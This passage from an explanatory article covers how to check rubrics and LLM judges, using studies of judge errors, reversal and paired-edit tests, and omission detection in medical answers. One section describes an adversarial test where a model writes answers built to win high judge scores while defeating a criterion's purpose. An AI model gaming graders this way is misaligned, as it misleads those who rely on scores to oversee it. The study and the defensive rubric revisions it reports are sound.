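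Also asking another company's model should help, because the three leading judges made mostly different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. Asking one judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote helped for the first three to five votes but very little after that, since repetition can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Changing the instructions had unpredictable effects. On coding, telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

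These results probably overstate how well judges handle an ordinary rubric. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because people couldn't label them consistently or lacked the evidence to do so. One such criterion required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date.

### Predicting the verdict without the answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an experiment in which a judge's verdicts seem to depend more on the rubric's wording than on the answer. A small judge graded answers from four small models, using criteria that included about 54,000 from two versions of HealthBench and 2,500 from a benchmark of research questions. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion's text alone. Even after corrections for one verdict being more common than the other, the classifier scored above the 0.5 expected from guessing,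 and sometimes above 0.8.

Some criteria are easier to meet than others, so predicting verdicts better than chance doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers. In the earlier example of recent chatbots, most answers met the medical criteria but only half had headings or a kind tone. Someone who guesses "met" for the three medical criteria and "unmet" for the other two, without reading any answers, will match a flawless judge 76% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 79%.

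The researchers acknowledge this explanation and don't claim that the wording causes the verdicts. They also had a model write two answers to the same request, one meeting a criterion and one violating it. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they reversed the criterion and kept the answer the same, the verdict changed for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

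These reversal tests are much better evidence of a faulty judge, because they compare verdicts on the same request. Even so, some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct. If "recommends fluids" becomes "warns against fluids", an answer that never mentions fluids fails both versions. The model that wrote the reversed versions was also small, although the researchers checked them by hand.

The reversal rates come from Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, and are a poor guide to current judges because small judges have improved a great deal since. In Peng and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, barely beat guessing on research reports, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1%. The method is still useful, since a developer can write a few dozen reversed pairs in a day and try them on any judge.

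### The right verdict for another reason

A judge can agree with an expert's verdict and still miss what worried the expert. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could tell when a medical answer omits information a patient needs to make a safe decision.

Three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini) scored two sets of answers with three types of rubric. The first set was 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed the omissions in these answers and rated how harmful each omission was. The second set came from 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

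The table shows how well the judges' scores separated complete answers from incomplete ones, measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Scoring at random would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Rubric | How the judge uses it | Clinicians' 540 answers | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General scale | Chooses one of three levels, from a serious omission to none | 0.50–0.56 | 0.50–0.64 |
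| Analytic scale | Gives 1 to 5 points according to possible harm | 0.49–0.56 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Checklist | Marks criteria for the particular question as met or unmet | 0.50–0.51 | Excluded |

Clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. Giving the judges worked examples made them flag more answers as incomplete but didn't make them better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones.

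The general scale shows that a rubric can pass a content check while specifying little. A panel of paediatricians would surely rate "leaves out nothing important" as relevant to safety. But that wording leaves the judge to decide what is important, so the panel would be approving the item without seeing what the judge will look for. The checklist did specify its criteria, but for the clinicians' 540 answers a model generated them, using criteria for two similar HealthBench questions as examples.

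On HealthBench, the checklist used physicians' criteria and scored 0.85 to 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues rightly exclude this result as circular, because GPT-4.1 had already used the same criteria to decide which answers were complete. The scores still suggest that different models apply the same written criteria similarly.

The researchers then compared reasons in the 8,725 cases where a judge and the clinician standard both called an answer incomplete. The judge identified the same main omission in 24.6% of them, gave partly overlapping reasons in 45.2% and gave entirely different reasons in 30.2%. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

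That case would count as a success in a tally of matching verdicts. But a developer who used the judge's explanation to improve the chatbot would add the advice about pre-eclampsia and not the warning about falling weights. The judge might then pass the new answer, even though the clinician's complaint still applied.

GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched, so the percentages are approximate. The judge's reason may sometimes be as good as the clinician's, since clinicians overlook things too. The 24.6% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which two clinicians name the same omission. The low AUC figures don't depend on GPT-5 Mini's comparison of reasons, but all three judges are now more than a year old.

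### Edits that should change the verdict

Chen and colleagues used a paired-edit test to study a narrow construct, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The test compares only the verdicts before and after a small edit, which avoids the problem of comparing explanations. Judges were steady under harmless edits but missed most of the important ones.

One model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked that each edit changed only what it was supposed to. Three people then read each pair without knowing which version was the original, and decided whether one version claimed more than the evidence allowed. A majority of them supported 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim. Seven LLM judges from other model families graded the sentences.

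A judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. Averaging the two measures would give both of these useless judges a score of 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the measures separately. They also compare sensitivity only at cut-offs where a judge keeps its verdict after at least 90% of harmless edits. The table shows some of the edits, with invented examples from fever advice.

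| Edit | Fever example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "Most fevers pass" becomes "All fevers pass" | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | "Stay at home if she is drinking" becomes "Stay at home" | 37.9% |
| Wider population | "Safe for children over one" becomes "Safe for children" | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | "This helps" becomes "This helps greatly" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "This may be a virus" becomes "This is a virus" | 21.0% |
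| Clauses reordered | Same advice in a different order | 8.4% |
| Formatting changed | Same advice as a list | 2.9% |

The first five edits should have changed the verdict, and the last two should not have. Judges noticed 38.3% of edits that broadened a claim and 26.2% of edits that made it more certain, and all seven judges showed this pattern. According to the paper's abstract, asking for accuracy affects the two kinds of edit in opposite ways, but the researchers didn't measure that.

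Of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56.1% of the meaningful edits and Llama 4 Scout only 9.3%. Most were small or inexpensive models, so a leading model would probably do better. The test also used single sentences about science, so it doesn't show that a judge would miss a tenfold dose error as easily as a missing "may".

The invariance figure is probably too high because it excludes two kinds of harmless edit, padding a sentence and adding detail. The researchers dropped these because the three readers couldn't agree on whether they change the sentence's claim. Both make answers longer, and other studies have found judges to be biased on longer answers.

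A rubric's author should avoid general criteria such as "doesn't overclaim". A criterion such as "says that a baby under three months with a fever needs prompt medical assessment" gives the judge a specific statement to look for. The author can then delete "under three months" from a good answer, or change it to "under three weeks", and see whether the verdict changes.

### High agreement and undeserved high scores

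Judges that agree closely may still give high scores to answers that defeat the purpose of a criterion. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in general rubrics, which apply one list of criteria to many prompts. They compared rubrics from six methods. Five, including their own, learn criteria from people's choices between answers, and the sixth, AgentEval, works from a description of the task.

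They audited the rubrics in four ways, which included having a panel of models check whether each criterion was well designed, for example whether it was clear and measured only one thing. They also measured how closely judges agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and how often a judge using the rubric chose the answer people preferred.

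In the fourth test, which was adversarial, one model wrote answers for each criterion that were intended to earn a high score while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scored them out of 10. If an answer got 7 or more, another model, which couldn't see the score, decided whether it violated the purpose. The last column of the table shows how often these attempts succeeded.

| Rubric source | Design checks passed, out of 5 | Agreement between judges | Preferred answer chosen | Undeserved high scores |
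|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, revised | 4.39 | 0.519 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

No source was best on all four measures, and a developer who looked at only one measure could defend almost any of these rubrics. Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement but also the highest rate of undeserved scores. Auto-Rubric did best on the last two measures, but it had the lowest agreement among judges, and in one dataset only 3% of its criteria applied to a typical prompt.

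Roy and colleagues revised their own rubric by giving a model examples of each criterion's failures and asking for new wording. The model could, for instance, limit when the criterion applied or cap the score if something essential was missing. They accepted a change only if it reduced undeserved scores without lowering agreement on a set of development examples. The rate of undeserved scores fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. When they ignored agreement, the rate fell to 29.9%, but agreement dropped from 0.531 to 0.488.

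The revision removed more than a fifth of the undeserved high scores but made agreement and preference accuracy very slightly worse. A developer who tracked only agreement and preference accuracy would have rejected it. Ordinary pairs of answers probably contain few attempts to exploit a criterion, so fixing the weakness hardly affects the verdicts on them.

The exact rates depend on the models involved. When the checking model flagged an answer as violating the criterion's purpose, a majority of three human annotators agreed only 72.7% of the time. If that agreement rate was the same before and after the revision, the rates confirmed by humans would be about 34% before and 26% after. A more skilful attacker could raise both.

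### The order of the checks

A developer should check a rubric's content first, then how the judge applies each criterion, and then how the scores relate to outcomes. Calibrating a judge on five criteria is of little use if the rubric is missing the most important one. If the scores don't match paediatricians' ratings, the developer can't tell whether the problem is in the rubric or the judge without having checked both.

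A check of how the judge applies the rubric has to cover each criterion separately, because errors can cancel out in the total. The tidy fever answer deserves 7 points out of 10, including 3 for dosing and none for urgent signs. A judge that wrongly gave it none for dosing and 3 for urgent signs would also give it 7 in total.

For each important criterion, the developer needs answers that clearly meet it and answers that clearly don't, and can create them by editing existing answers. Suppose the criterion is that an answer lists the signs that a child needs urgent care, and the developer deletes those signs from 60 varied answers. If the judge marks the criterion as unmet in all 60, its true miss rate is probably below 5%. Its verdict should also stay the same when only the layout changes. Reading a sample of its explanations would show whether it failed an answer for the omission that a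 paediatrician would name.

The outside standard used for outcomes also needs checking. RewardBench, a widely used set of paired answers, limits the length of its preferred answers so that judges can't succeed by favouring long ones. Chen and colleagues found that this limit reversed the bias, so always choosing the shorter answer is now right for 59.7% of pairs. A developer whose judge does well on RewardBench should compare its score with that figure before treating the score as evidence of good judgment.

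The developer may also need to start over because of outcomes. If the judge applies every criterion correctly but parents still misread the doses in high-scoring answers, the blueprint probably misses something about how families use the advice.

### Dropping the criteria a judge reads badly

Once a developer has an accuracy figure for each criterion, it is tempting to delete the lowest. Suppose the fever rubric now includes a criterion for asking about missing facts, and the judge agrees with paediatricians like this:

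| Criterion | Agreement with paediatricians |
|---|---|
| Clear headings | 99% |
| Fluids | 98% |
| Safe dosing | 97% |
| Urgent signs | 90% |
| Kind tone | 85% |
| Asks about missing facts | 75% |

Deleting the last criterion raises average agreement from 91% to 94%. It also cuts the rubric's urgent care requirements from two to one, and an answer no longer loses marks for failing to ask how long the child has been ill. Similarly, the image judge's poor reading of braille would have been a reason to delete the braille criterion, which covered one of the things blind participants cared about most.

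In another revision with a similar result, Roy and colleagues replaced criteria that only weakly predicted which answer people preferred with criteria that predicted it better. Preference accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the share of criteria that applied to a typical prompt fell from 58% to 34%. That may be acceptable when the goal is to predict preferences, but a safety rubric may include a criterion that people's preferences seldom reflect precisely because most people don't know the danger.

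The developer has better options than deleting the criterion. Rewording it or using another model as the judge may solve the problem, and rewording is the better first step if paediatricians also disagree about whether answers meet the criterion. If the judge still applies the criterion wrongly, a paediatrician can score just that criterion, which would take less than two hours for 200 answers at 30 seconds each.

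A criterion that neither people nor models can apply consistently would add mostly noise to the score. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond note that test developers can state in a test's definition which parts of the domain the test doesn't measure. A rubric developer could likewise remove the criterion from the automated score but keep it in the blueprint, marked as unmeasured, so that nobody reads a high score as evidence that the chatbot asks the right questions.
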